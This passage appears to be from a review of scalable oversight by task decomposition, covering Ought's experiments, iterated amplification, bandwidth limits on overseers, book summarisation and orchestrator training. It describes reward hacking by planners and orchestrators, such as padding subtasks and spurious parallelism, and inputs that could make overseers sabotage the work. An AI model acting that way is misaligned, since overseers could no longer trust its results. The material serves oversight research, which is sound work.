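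From September to November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, 41 people worked in turn, but nobody found a faulty line of code because nobody had time to understand enough of the program. On another, the group's answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million. Some participants began labelling their notes so that others could see what to skip, and later participants sometimes spent their turns tidying the document and writing down what to do next. One participant made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

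The players solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but they spent a total of 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. That might not have been enough even for one person working without interruption. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players. Ought's team did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and most players had little chance to practise. The results suggest that beginners lose a lot of time handing work over, but we can't tell from them how well an experienced team would do, or how a tree of separate questions would compare with a chain.

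Ordinary companies provide much more evidence, and sceptics think it supports the same conclusion. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. If they could divide the job cleanly, together they would do as well as an owner with legal training. Sceptics expect the legally trained owner to do better, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of money to solve the problem. Engineers describe similar trouble. Sometimes the best fix for a faulty laser is to change the software, which a person responsible only for the laser might never consider.

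Christiano and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from organisations, which often achieve far more than any one member could. They add that a tree of copies of one model would avoid some of the usual problems of organisations, because the copies have no careers to protect and no competing interests. Since the same model fills every position, designers would need to work out only once how the copies can cooperate well.

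The sceptics answer that even small companies where everyone wants the same thing have trouble coordinating, because explaining a problem takes time. Also, if each person in a very large tree passes on whatever seems most urgent or persuasive, a striking mistake near the bottom could reach the top.

The sceptics' evidence is not decisive for training, because amplification needs only some improvement. A company can waste half its effort on meetings and still do better than one employee. The evidence matters more when an overseer wants to trust a verdict, because one part that people can't separate from the rest may be enough to make the verdict wrong, even if they have split everything else perfectly.

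### Judging an argument one step at a time

A later experiment came closer to the oversight problem because its participants judged claims instead of solving puzzles. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. That expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

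Each judge saw one step at a time, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

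Without any evidence, participants did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, of which ten were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, did almost as well, with nine of the 11 accepted claims being true. Some judges of the two-level arguments also saw more text, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the extra level helped.

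These are the best figures the researchers could get, because they chose the pass mark and the method of combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The best result for two-level arguments came from using almost the lowest estimate for each step. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. Judgements that used no evidence could also reach 55% with the most favourable settings. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

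Under another choice of settings, the method accepted nine false claims, eight of them because the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading. But Ebert wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, which gave no direct way to point out what was missing from the argument.

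Under the same settings, the method rejected 12 true claims. In half of these cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, which made it hard to fit into a small argument. For example, one review described a woman's bad day in sympathetic detail. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, although no single sentence said much about its quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but had not tested this. In eight of the 12 cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also contributed to the rejection.

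The experiment had other weaknesses. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, though the researchers tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who reported that it had affected them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. Most importantly, the experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for and were told to choose claims that a two-level argument would support well. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a claim chosen for other reasons could be split this way.

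## Choosing who writes the decomposition

The film-review experiment needed only 49 arguments, so Ought's employees could write them by hand. A project that needs thousands of splits has to find a decomposer that takes less staff time. The choice of decomposer also affects reliability, because each kind needs different knowledge and tends to make different mistakes.

### Four kinds of decomposer

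| Decomposer | What it has to know | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The subject and the particular case | Expert time for every task | Gaps the expert doesn't notice |
| A fixed rule | The structure that all tasks of one kind share | Design work at the start | Ignoring what is unusual about a case |
| A prompted model | The subject, from its earlier training | Computing power, and time to check the split | Missing or irrelevant subtasks |
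| A trained model | What made earlier splits succeed | Training tasks and a way to score splits | Splits that score well without helping |

It makes sense for a person to write the decomposition when a task is rare and a mistake would be expensive. A city chooses a transit system once in several decades, so a planner can take the time to write the questions, perhaps with a model suggesting ones the planner forgot.

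A fixed rule suits large numbers of similar tasks. The rule that cuts a novel into chunks works on any novel because it doesn't depend on the plot. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate rule for software, in which the steps are always design, coding, code completion, review and testing. A fixed list makes results less variable, since the model doesn't have to plan. It also lets designers add a step, such as a screen for unsafe outputs, to address a known weakness. But the list stays the same even when a task needs different steps.

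A prompted model can write a new split for every task without any training data, so it is useful when tasks vary a lot and someone can check the result. According to Yang and colleagues, the model may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones, and the subtasks may even no longer address the original question. A common compromise is for people to write the outline and a model to fill in the details.

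Training a decomposer makes sense when there are many varied tasks and some way to tell which splits worked, though finding a way to tell is most of the difficulty.

### No single best split

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared six ways of using one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The simplest was to ask for the answer directly. Two others asked the model to work in steps within a single reply. The remaining three used separate calls for separate subtasks. The best method varied from test to test:

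| Test | Direct answer | Best method | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 32.8 | Reasoning in steps within one reply | 93.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.1 | A full plan, carried out in order | 52.1 |
| Programming | 83.6 | One subtask at a time, choosing the next after each result | 89.9 |
| Stories using five trivia answers | 46.5 | A plan with parallel branches | 64.3 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 60.3 | A plan with parallel branches | 65.2 |

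On the story task, carrying out a full plan in order through separate calls took about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single-reply method that used the most. The ranking of methods depends on the test. In a second comparison, where another model graded the answers, reasoning within one reply came first for programming. Liu and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step method lost its lead because it could not run the code.

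Their own system has a model choose the method for each question and then rate its confidence in the answer. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method. On the programming test it scored 88.6, slightly below the best single method. On that test and the fact-combining one, it used about a quarter of the average number of tokens. Without the confidence check, the programming score fell to 86.0 and token use fell by about 11%. The check therefore catches some errors for a modest number of extra tokens, but it still relies on a model to judge its own work.

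Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the models that wrote the plan and carried it out. On mathematics problems, a larger model for the subtasks raised accuracy more than a larger model for the plan. They therefore recommend using a larger model for the subtasks and a basic one to split the task. This is reasonable advice for getting work done, but if people answer the leaf tasks, they can't be scaled up as a model can, so the split is the part left to improve.

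The right split can also depend on who will do the subtasks. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, studied this with small programs that transform lists. One task is to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. One model, the decomposer, predicts the list after the first step, which should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A second model, the solver, writes the operation that produces that list.

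A decomposer trained only to imitate reference splits predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, but no operation in the programming language can produce this list, because it would have to turn one of the 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

The researchers trained a second decomposer with an extra reward for subgoals from which the solver was likely to write the correct next step. On one set of tasks, this decomposer matched the reference subgoal in 31.7% of steps, compared with 79.2% for the imitator, yet the solver finished more of the tasks with it (73.6% against 66.5%). On text tasks where the order of steps was fixed, the solver finished 94.1% with either decomposer, which suggests the gain came from choosing among possible splits.

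The reference splits were still better overall, and the solver solved 94.7% of tasks when it received them directly. But across two test sets totaling 2,000 tasks, the trained decomposer solved about 63 tasks on which the reference splits failed. There may therefore be no single correct decomposition. A split that suits a model may not suit a human overseer, who finds different things difficult.

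### Learning from people's repairs

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already tried to tailor decompositions to people. GPT-4 wrote a program for a competition problem. A decomposer then rewrote the program as several functions, each with a description of its subtask, and a check compared the two versions' outputs on the test cases. A human programmer then tried to find and fix the bugs.

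The researchers wanted splits with a high *assistive value*, which they define as

η(A_d) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_dᵗ) dt

A_d is the split program, and A_dᵗ is the same program after someone has worked on it for time t. The function eval gives the share of test cases that the program passes, and T is the time limit. Adding up this share over the whole period rewards a split for fast repairs as well as for a good final program.

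Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and the time limit is 30 minutes. If one split lets the programmer fix everything after 20 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. If another lets the programmer do so after five minutes, its value is 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 27.

To find out what raises this value, the researchers had programmers repair programs using different splits and explain how each split had helped or hindered them. They then put five pairs of better and worse splits into GPT-4's prompts. One prompt had GPT-4 critique a draft split, another had it revise the split, and a third had it choose among the revisions. GPT-4's weights never changed, so this decomposer lies between a prompted model and a trained one. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Code Llama, to copy the decomposer's splits.

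Thirty programmers took part, for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists. The test used 30 problems on which GPT-4's own program had failed. Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs without a split and 63.3% with one, more than twice as many. The paper reports this as 33.3% more problems, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Experts improved from 56.7% to 90.0%, so non-experts with a split did about as well as experts without one. With a split, non-experts reached a 68% pass rate on the test cases in 12 minutes instead of 40. The splits made little difference to problems that took less than 25 minutes anyway.

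Some splits helped by making omissions easier to see. In one program, the decomposer put two special cases into their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. A fixed rule that gave every loop and if-statement its own function produced the simplest pieces, but it helped people less than the learned splits did.

Programmers who compared two splits without repairing the programs picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. So when an overseer approves a split because it looks sensible, that approval may be almost no evidence that the split is useful.

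Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the study is now a poor guide to how much help people need with model-written programs. Its non-experts were also fairly skilled, and Wen and colleagues did not test splits on errors that people tend to overlook. The method remains relevant, but it relied on test cases to show whether each repair worked.

### A planner and a human-level judge

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose training a decomposer for tasks beyond human ability. They argue that splitting by hand, as in iterated amplification, would be hard to scale to such tasks. Their position paper contains no experiments.

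The proposal needs a *planner*, a strong reasoning model that splits tasks and recombines the answers. It also needs a *human-level judge*, a weaker model that developers keep retraining on human feedback so that it follows changes in people's values. A *correctness verifier* checks complete solutions by fixed rules. One round of training works like this:

1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
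2. The judge solves each subtask and scores the solution.
3. The planner combines the solutions into a complete one.
4. The verifier scores the complete solution for correctness.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner to earn a higher total reward.

The total reward is R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where R is the verifier's score and each r is the judge's score for one subtask. If every well-solved subtask adds a point, the formula as written lets a planner raise its reward by splitting the work into more subtasks, whether or not the extra ones help.

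The paper illustrates a different problem using the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The planner creates three subtasks: ask a guest for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table at a given restaurant. Each is harmless, so a judge looking at them separately should approve all three.

The planner can combine them sensibly by asking every guest, finding a restaurant they all like and booking it once. But it can also book every restaurant that any guest mentions and look for the common one afterwards. If six guests each name three restaurants, the agent makes 18 bookings, 17 more than the group needs. A verifier that checks only whether the group has a table at a suitable restaurant would accept both plans.

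Mai and colleagues assume that a planner that receives feedback on the values in each part will learn to build complete solutions that also respect those values. They call this *part-to-complete generalization*, and it replaces iterated amplification's assumption that people can split the task. They expect it to hold to some extent but say it needs testing. They also assume that the judge is competent at the subtasks, although Bowkis and colleagues point out that subtasks of fuzzy work still require judgement.

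The paper suggests three remedies:

- **Restrict how the planner may combine solutions.** A ban on loops inside loops would rule out the faulty program in the example. But a planner could still merge everyone's preferences into one list and book each restaurant in a single loop.
- **Keep the subtasks about as difficult as a human-level judge can handle.** If they are too simple, more of the important logic moves into the combination, which the judge doesn't see. One larger subtask, "find a suitable restaurant and book it", would put the order of the steps in front of the judge.
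- **Have the judge assess a summary of the complete solution.** This could expose the extra bookings, provided that the summary mentions them.

The group's project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, describes a plan to train such a planner to write subtasks that a weaker model can carry out, using a restricted format. It still lists part-to-complete generalization and reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the designers wanted) as central questions.

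### The missing check on the final answer

Both of these projects depend on a check of the finished work. Training a decomposer means comparing the results of different splits, which requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. But people turn to decomposition because they can't judge the result as a whole, so the training signal is missing where a trained decomposer would be most useful for oversight.

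This circularity is less severe for the tasks Mai and colleagues have in mind, where rules can establish that a solution is correct but not whether people would find it acceptable. It is more severe for the transit comparison, where nobody has rules for establishing either.

One possible way out is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to others. Developers now train models to delegate in much this way. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an *orchestrator*, a main agent that creates subagents and gives them work. Its reward during training is

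r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. With that term alone, the orchestrator might learn to do everything itself, which the developers call "serial collapse", so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. That reward can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The developers therefore added r_finish, which rewards completed subtasks. They reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so eventually only the final result counts.

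On broad search tasks, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 79.0% on a measure of how completely and accurately they found the required items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. They also worked up to 4.5 times faster. But running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee more speed. When *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

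The Kimi developers trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did its part well. Puppeteer, a 2025 system from Tsinghua University and OpenBMB, also has fixed subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the subagents' existing abilities then limit how much the system can improve.

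Other projects depend on known answers even more directly. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 3,742 mathematics questions, keeping only those that a larger model answered correctly in some but not all of its eight attempts. This gives a clear training signal but leaves out every question that the larger model never got right.

*E³-Orch* (2026) adds a reward for the "completeness" of a plan, meaning that the plan is well formed and can be carried out. A transit plan that never mentions noise could therefore earn the full completeness reward. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from subagents to give the orchestrator more detailed guidance, but still also rewards the final result. Subagents may be able to report a confusing instruction, but they are less likely to notice a subtask that the orchestrator never assigned.

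The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) can learn what to delegate by imitating expert decisions. Imitation needs no check on the final answer, but it does need an expert who already knows how to split the task. *AOrchestra* also describes a way to improve the orchestrator's instructions over repeated runs without retraining it.

There is some evidence that skill at splitting carries over to new problems. Without retraining, Zenkner and colleagues' decomposer solved 42.3% of list problems from an independent source, compared with 33.0% for the imitator. But these problems were still similar to the training tasks, and each had a checkable answer. A question about a city's transport policy is much less like the training tasks. The delegation projects also aim to get work done, so success on their tests doesn't show that the splits would help a person judge the work.

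### Training with fewer answers

Another option is to score the split itself. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a model to check claims against a document by asking and answering a series of questions. At first, a second model rated how relevant each question was, but it gave almost every question about 0.9. It could not pick out the useful questions, just as the programmers who compared splits by eye could not pick out the useful splits.

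Two of their rewards work by removing information instead. The coverage reward tests whether a judge model can reach the right verdict from the answers alone, without seeing the document. If it can't, the questions have probably missed something. The necessity reward removes one answer at a time. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right only with its answer, ½ if the verdict is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −1 if it is right only without the answer. The series gets the score of its worst question, so that good questions can't offset a harmful one.

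The necessity reward seems to matter most on unfamiliar material. Without it, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.0% on two outside datasets but barely changed on the nine familiar ones.

Both rewards normally require the correct verdict. Roy Dipta and colleagues also trained a version with correct verdicts for only 10% of the claims, using the majority verdict from several of the model's own attempts for the rest. Its accuracy was 84.6% on familiar datasets and 69.7% on outside ones, close to the fully supervised version's 86.3% and 69.8%. Before training, however, the same model had already scored 83.7% and 68.5% with the better of two simple prompts in each case, so the result is limited evidence of an escape from the circularity. A majority vote works as a substitute when the model is usually right. If most attempts at the transit question overlooked noise, training would reward overlooking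 it.

A third approach relies on the overseer's knowledge of what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. A model turns the request into a tree of small decisions, such as how the site should display its contents. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or says they don't care or don't know. The model revises the rest of the tree after each set of answers and finally writes the specification. The overseer gives guidance before the work starts, when a misunderstanding is easier to fix.

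To test this, the researchers wrote specifications for 37 cases based on real websites and had a model play the user, with access to the intended specification. They then measured what share of the intended requirements appeared in the result:

| Model writing the specification | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
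| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement compares the last two columns for Gemini. Ordinary conversation had made Gemini's result worse, so the gain over no conversation was only 19%. The only evidence from a real user comes from one non-expert who worked through ten cases, and the specifications improved as the conversation went on.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the questioning model with a penalty for each question that the simulated user answered with "don't care". This penalty requires no expert and no correct answer. The average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%, but it fell on two of the three parts of the specification left out of training. When they added rewards based on the intended specification, the average reached 55.9%.

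The penalty makes sense because people can often tell whether a question matters to them. But users can't react to a question the model never asks, and they may not care about a technical detail that turns out to be important. In the transit case, residents could say how much noise bothers them, but not whether a passenger forecast is sound. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

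When no good decomposer is available, it may be better to leave the task whole. For tasks that are hard to split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision among experts in different fields. The experts provide complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer instead of giving the right one. A heart specialist, for instance, might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. Such a label contains less information than a diagnosis, but nobody has to work out how to divide the diagnosis into steps.

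## Deciding what each overseer sees

A split determines which questions the overseers answer, but someone also has to decide what each overseer reads. In the transit example, one overseer might estimate delays on a single route from ten pages of timetable records. Another might read that estimate and several more to compare the reliability of the two designs. The overseer who chooses a design may read only three conclusions, on usefulness, cost and risk.

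Recursion therefore makes an overseer's evidence depend on their level. An overseer near the leaves sees a fragment of the source without knowing what the rest contains. An overseer near the top sees the whole question, but their only evidence is the answers from lower levels. Suppose the timetable figures leave out the winter months, as noted in a footnote to the records. The person estimating delays might not think this worth passing on. The person choosing a design would then never learn about the omission, though it matters a lot because one of the routes climbs a hill that ices over.

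### Small pieces and large pieces

Designers can choose how much each overseer reads. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders describes two versions of the method. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for each task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and sees the results of any subtask they delegate. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a person can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers to subquestions.

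The messages are very short. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders estimates that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. An overseer could read one sentence of a construction report, but not a page.

Such an overseer can still work with long documents by passing them on unread. Suppose the question is whether [design A] or [design B] costs less, where the brackets stand for files that the overseer doesn't open. The overseer asks one copy to find the total cost in the first file and another to find it in the second. Each copy sends back a number, which the overseer passes unopened to a third copy. That copy compares the two numbers, one digit at a time if necessary, and the overseer then reads a single letter, A or B.

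Overseers work in this awkward way for security. Some inputs might make an overseer sabotage the work, and Saunders mentions misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as examples. A ten-word message leaves little room for either, and people could test a set of 10⁸ messages directly. At 30 seconds each, this would take a little over 400 working years, which a large company could manage, but no company could test 10³⁰ messages.

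High-bandwidth oversight gives up this protection. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of receiving a harmful input, a tree of a million copies would have about a 63% chance of receiving at least one. The corrupted copy could then pass the same text to others.

Low-bandwidth oversight loses much of what people know but can't put into words, like the bilingual editor's judgement of the joke. According to *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the lost knowledge probably includes what a request means as well as how to carry it out.

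Christiano is more hopeful, partly because of a game he played about the contents of images. One debater says a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this with a claim about the angle at which two lines meet. If the debaters keep disagreeing, they end up at a single pixel, the only part of the picture the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's post objects that people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how they do it. In that case, the honest debater has no simpler claim to offer.

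Designers also have to work out more in advance when the pieces are small, because nobody in the tree sees enough to notice that harmless steps have combined badly. Saunders gives the example of splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" into a question about the user's values and a question about which action is best by those values. Both questions sound reasonable, but together they make the system pursue its own estimate of the user's values, which might be wrong. An overseer who saw the whole plan might ask the user instead.

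Saunders warns against crediting a single system with the advantages of both versions. High-bandwidth oversight resembles ordinary human thinking, and developers could try it today. But Christiano's confidence that the method could stay safe as systems grow more capable applied mostly to the low-bandwidth version, which hardly resembles human thinking. Experiments with large pieces are still informative about small ones, since a task that people can't split into 15-minute jobs won't split into single sentences either.

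Commenters also discussed having a high-bandwidth tree design a low-bandwidth overseer and then stop. A tree of 10¹⁵ copies might avoid attacks that a tree of 10²⁰ would encounter. But if the smaller tree did encounter one, its design could expose the people who check that design to the harmful input.

### Two hundred passages per novel

OpenAI's 2021 book-summary project used pieces of a few hundred words, which is far too long for low-bandwidth oversight but a tiny part of a novel. The team had little choice, because its GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

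Wu and colleagues wrote a program that cut each book into passages, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it could. The passages were the leaf tasks. Most trees had three levels of summaries above them:

| Level | What the model and the labeller see | Steps in an average book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| First | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
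| Second | Up to 8 first-level summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| Top | The second-level summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The 200 passages total about 120,000 tokens. At the top level, the labeller sees at most about 1,150 tokens of summaries, just under 1% of the book's length.

A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow by itself, so the program also supplied earlier summaries from the same level. In a leaf task, the passage and the new summary left about 1,300 tokens for these earlier summaries, enough for ten at full length. The model's input therefore included summaries of the previous ten passages, but often nothing about how the book began. It never included anything from later in the book.

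One model wrote the summaries at every level. The team had started with separate models for the leaves and the first level, but found that a single model worked better. One model could do every step because each was the same task of turning a longer text into a shorter one.

Training began with the leaves from the opening of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the team added the first-level summary above them, and later the rest of the tree. A model trained only on the opening section did about as well on complete books as models trained on the full tree.

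At each step, the labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. If a leaf summary confused two characters, a labeller one level up was supposed to reward a summary that faithfully repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book when the input made no sense, but decided against it because the models couldn't take in enough text to do the same, and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' job.

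Most of the 50-fold saving in labelling time came from not reading whole books. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. In the time they spent producing 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could often judge an AI system's action if they investigated it for long enough, but that a developer can spend only a limited number of hours on each action. A method that takes too long to use in training may still be practical as an occasional check, and Wu and colleagues used whole-book reading this way.

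The researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, none of which the model could have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, hence the claim that the model matched people on about 5% of books. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Its book summaries also scored lower than its work on individual steps, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

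### Details that never reach the top

The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also picked out unimportant events and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model had trouble with flashbacks and gave too much space to the early part of a book.

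A test with a separate question-answering model suggests that some of this information was lost late in the process. The model answered questions about books better from the summaries one level below the top than from the final summary, scoring 21.0 rather than 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. This isn't surprising, since the lower summaries were longer, but it means the tree still contained useful material that the person at the top couldn't see.

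Other information was missing or wrong from the start. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a leaf summary may leave out a clue because nothing in the passage shows that it will matter 200 pages later.

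Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment run through a whole book. Each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes. A better model at the leaves might not help, because it would correctly judge each sign to be minor. In the same way, an auditor could miss a fraud made up of hundreds of small payments if each assistant reported only the large ones.

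One remedy is to tell the people or models at the leaves what the top-level overseer wants to know. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about books, repeating each question at every step and asking for either an answer or a summary of anything relevant. The final text contained correct answers to 29 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Another 8 could be partly answered or inferred, compared with 12 for ordinary summaries. The researchers judged these answers themselves and called the sample small. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to go through the whole book again for each question.

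### Inputs unlike the training data

Training is more complicated above the leaves because the model's inputs there are summaries that a model wrote. Wu and colleagues used their best existing model to write the lower summaries, collected human judgements on the next level up, and trained a new model on those judgements. But the new model wrote different leaf summaries, so when it ran through a whole book, its first-level inputs no longer looked like those in its training data.

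Suppose the old model always named the characters, while the new one mostly uses pronouns. At the first level, the new model has to combine a dozen summaries about "he" and "she", although it was trained on summaries with names. Its output will then be less reliable, and because that output becomes its input at the second level, the input there will be even further from anything in training. These inputs are outside the *training distribution*, the range of examples the model learned from. Wu and colleagues call a shift that a model causes through its own outputs "auto-induced distributional shift". The shift recurs with each new round of training. Similarly, H′ had to keep training in the 2018 experiments because H responded differently as X improved.

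Wu and colleagues never measured how much damage this did. They found that further training on the leaves usually improved the ratings one level up, which was one reason to train the lower levels first. Training on the full tree was disappointing, and the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. They couldn't explain the drop and didn't rule out a bug or chance.

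Poor inputs also make people less reliable. Labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they saw were less coherent. Human feedback on the upper levels is therefore less useful until the lower levels are reasonably good.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Keeping the tree lets an overseer trace a statement to its source. Suppose the false marriage proposal had reached the final summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. The overseer could find it in one of about three second-level summaries, then in one of about eight summaries below that one, and then in one of 10 to 13 leaf summaries. They would reach a single passage after reading at most about two dozen short texts. In this case, they would also have to read on in the chapter, because the passage misled the model when read alone.

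Wu and colleagues recommend this for fairly isolated facts. It works less well for a claim about a book's theme, which may depend on dozens of passages.

Some statements in the summaries have no source in the book. A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy, which the model knew from its earlier training. In another test, the team renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, but the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. A reader who traced that name down the tree would find that it entered at a leaf and wasn't in the passage, but omissions can't be traced this way because they leave nothing in the summary to look up.

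### What longer context windows have changed

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. A novel of 120,000 tokens would fit in the 272,000-token window of OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer would no longer have to split it. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), which tests models on writing press releases about German court decisions, models with large windows could read an entire decision, while smaller models still had to work from chunks and summaries of summaries.

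Fitting a text into the window doesn't mean that the model uses all of it well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, found that GPT-5 could pick out one phrase from a very long text but did much worse when the answer depended on most of the text. They compared it with a system that keeps the text outside the model's window. The main model at first sees little more than the text's length and its opening words. It then writes short programs that search the text, cut out the parts it wants and send them to other copies or to a smaller model. Here are the scores out of 100 on two of their tests:

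| Method | Combining information from almost every line (131,000 tokens) | Comparing almost every pair of entries (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Choosing parts, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Choosing parts, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Repeated summarising hardly helped, because it forces the model to discard details before it's clear which ones will matter. In the recursive system, the main model can return to the source at any time, unlike the labellers in the book project.

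Splitting a text that a model could read directly can also worsen performance. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that recursive models often did worse than the underlying model on inputs shorter than about 131,000 tokens. This is compatible with the large gain on the 32,000-token test above, which is unusually demanding because the model has to compare many pairs. A document's length is therefore a poor guide to whether splitting it will help.

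Long inputs still cause problems in more recent work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models doing long searches gave up or gave hesitant wrong answers well before their context windows were full. *LongNovel* (2026) is a set of tests for finding false statements in summaries of novels, with texts of up to about 100,000 tokens. The tests are designed so that finding the errors requires comparing chapters, which an overseer who sees only one passage can't do.

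Showing a model only small pieces of a task can help it learn. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a model that sees a complete chain of reasoning may pick up a shortcut that works only on the training examples. That shortcut may not be visible if each call sees only its own part.

The main change for oversight since 2021 is that models can take in more text at once. A current model could summarise one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* with the rest of the novel in view, and would be less likely to mistake a dance for a wedding. A person still needs about 12 hours to read a book, so the designer still has to choose which parts to show people, even if the model has read everything.

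### Teams that could look but don't

Access to the whole also helps only if someone uses it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

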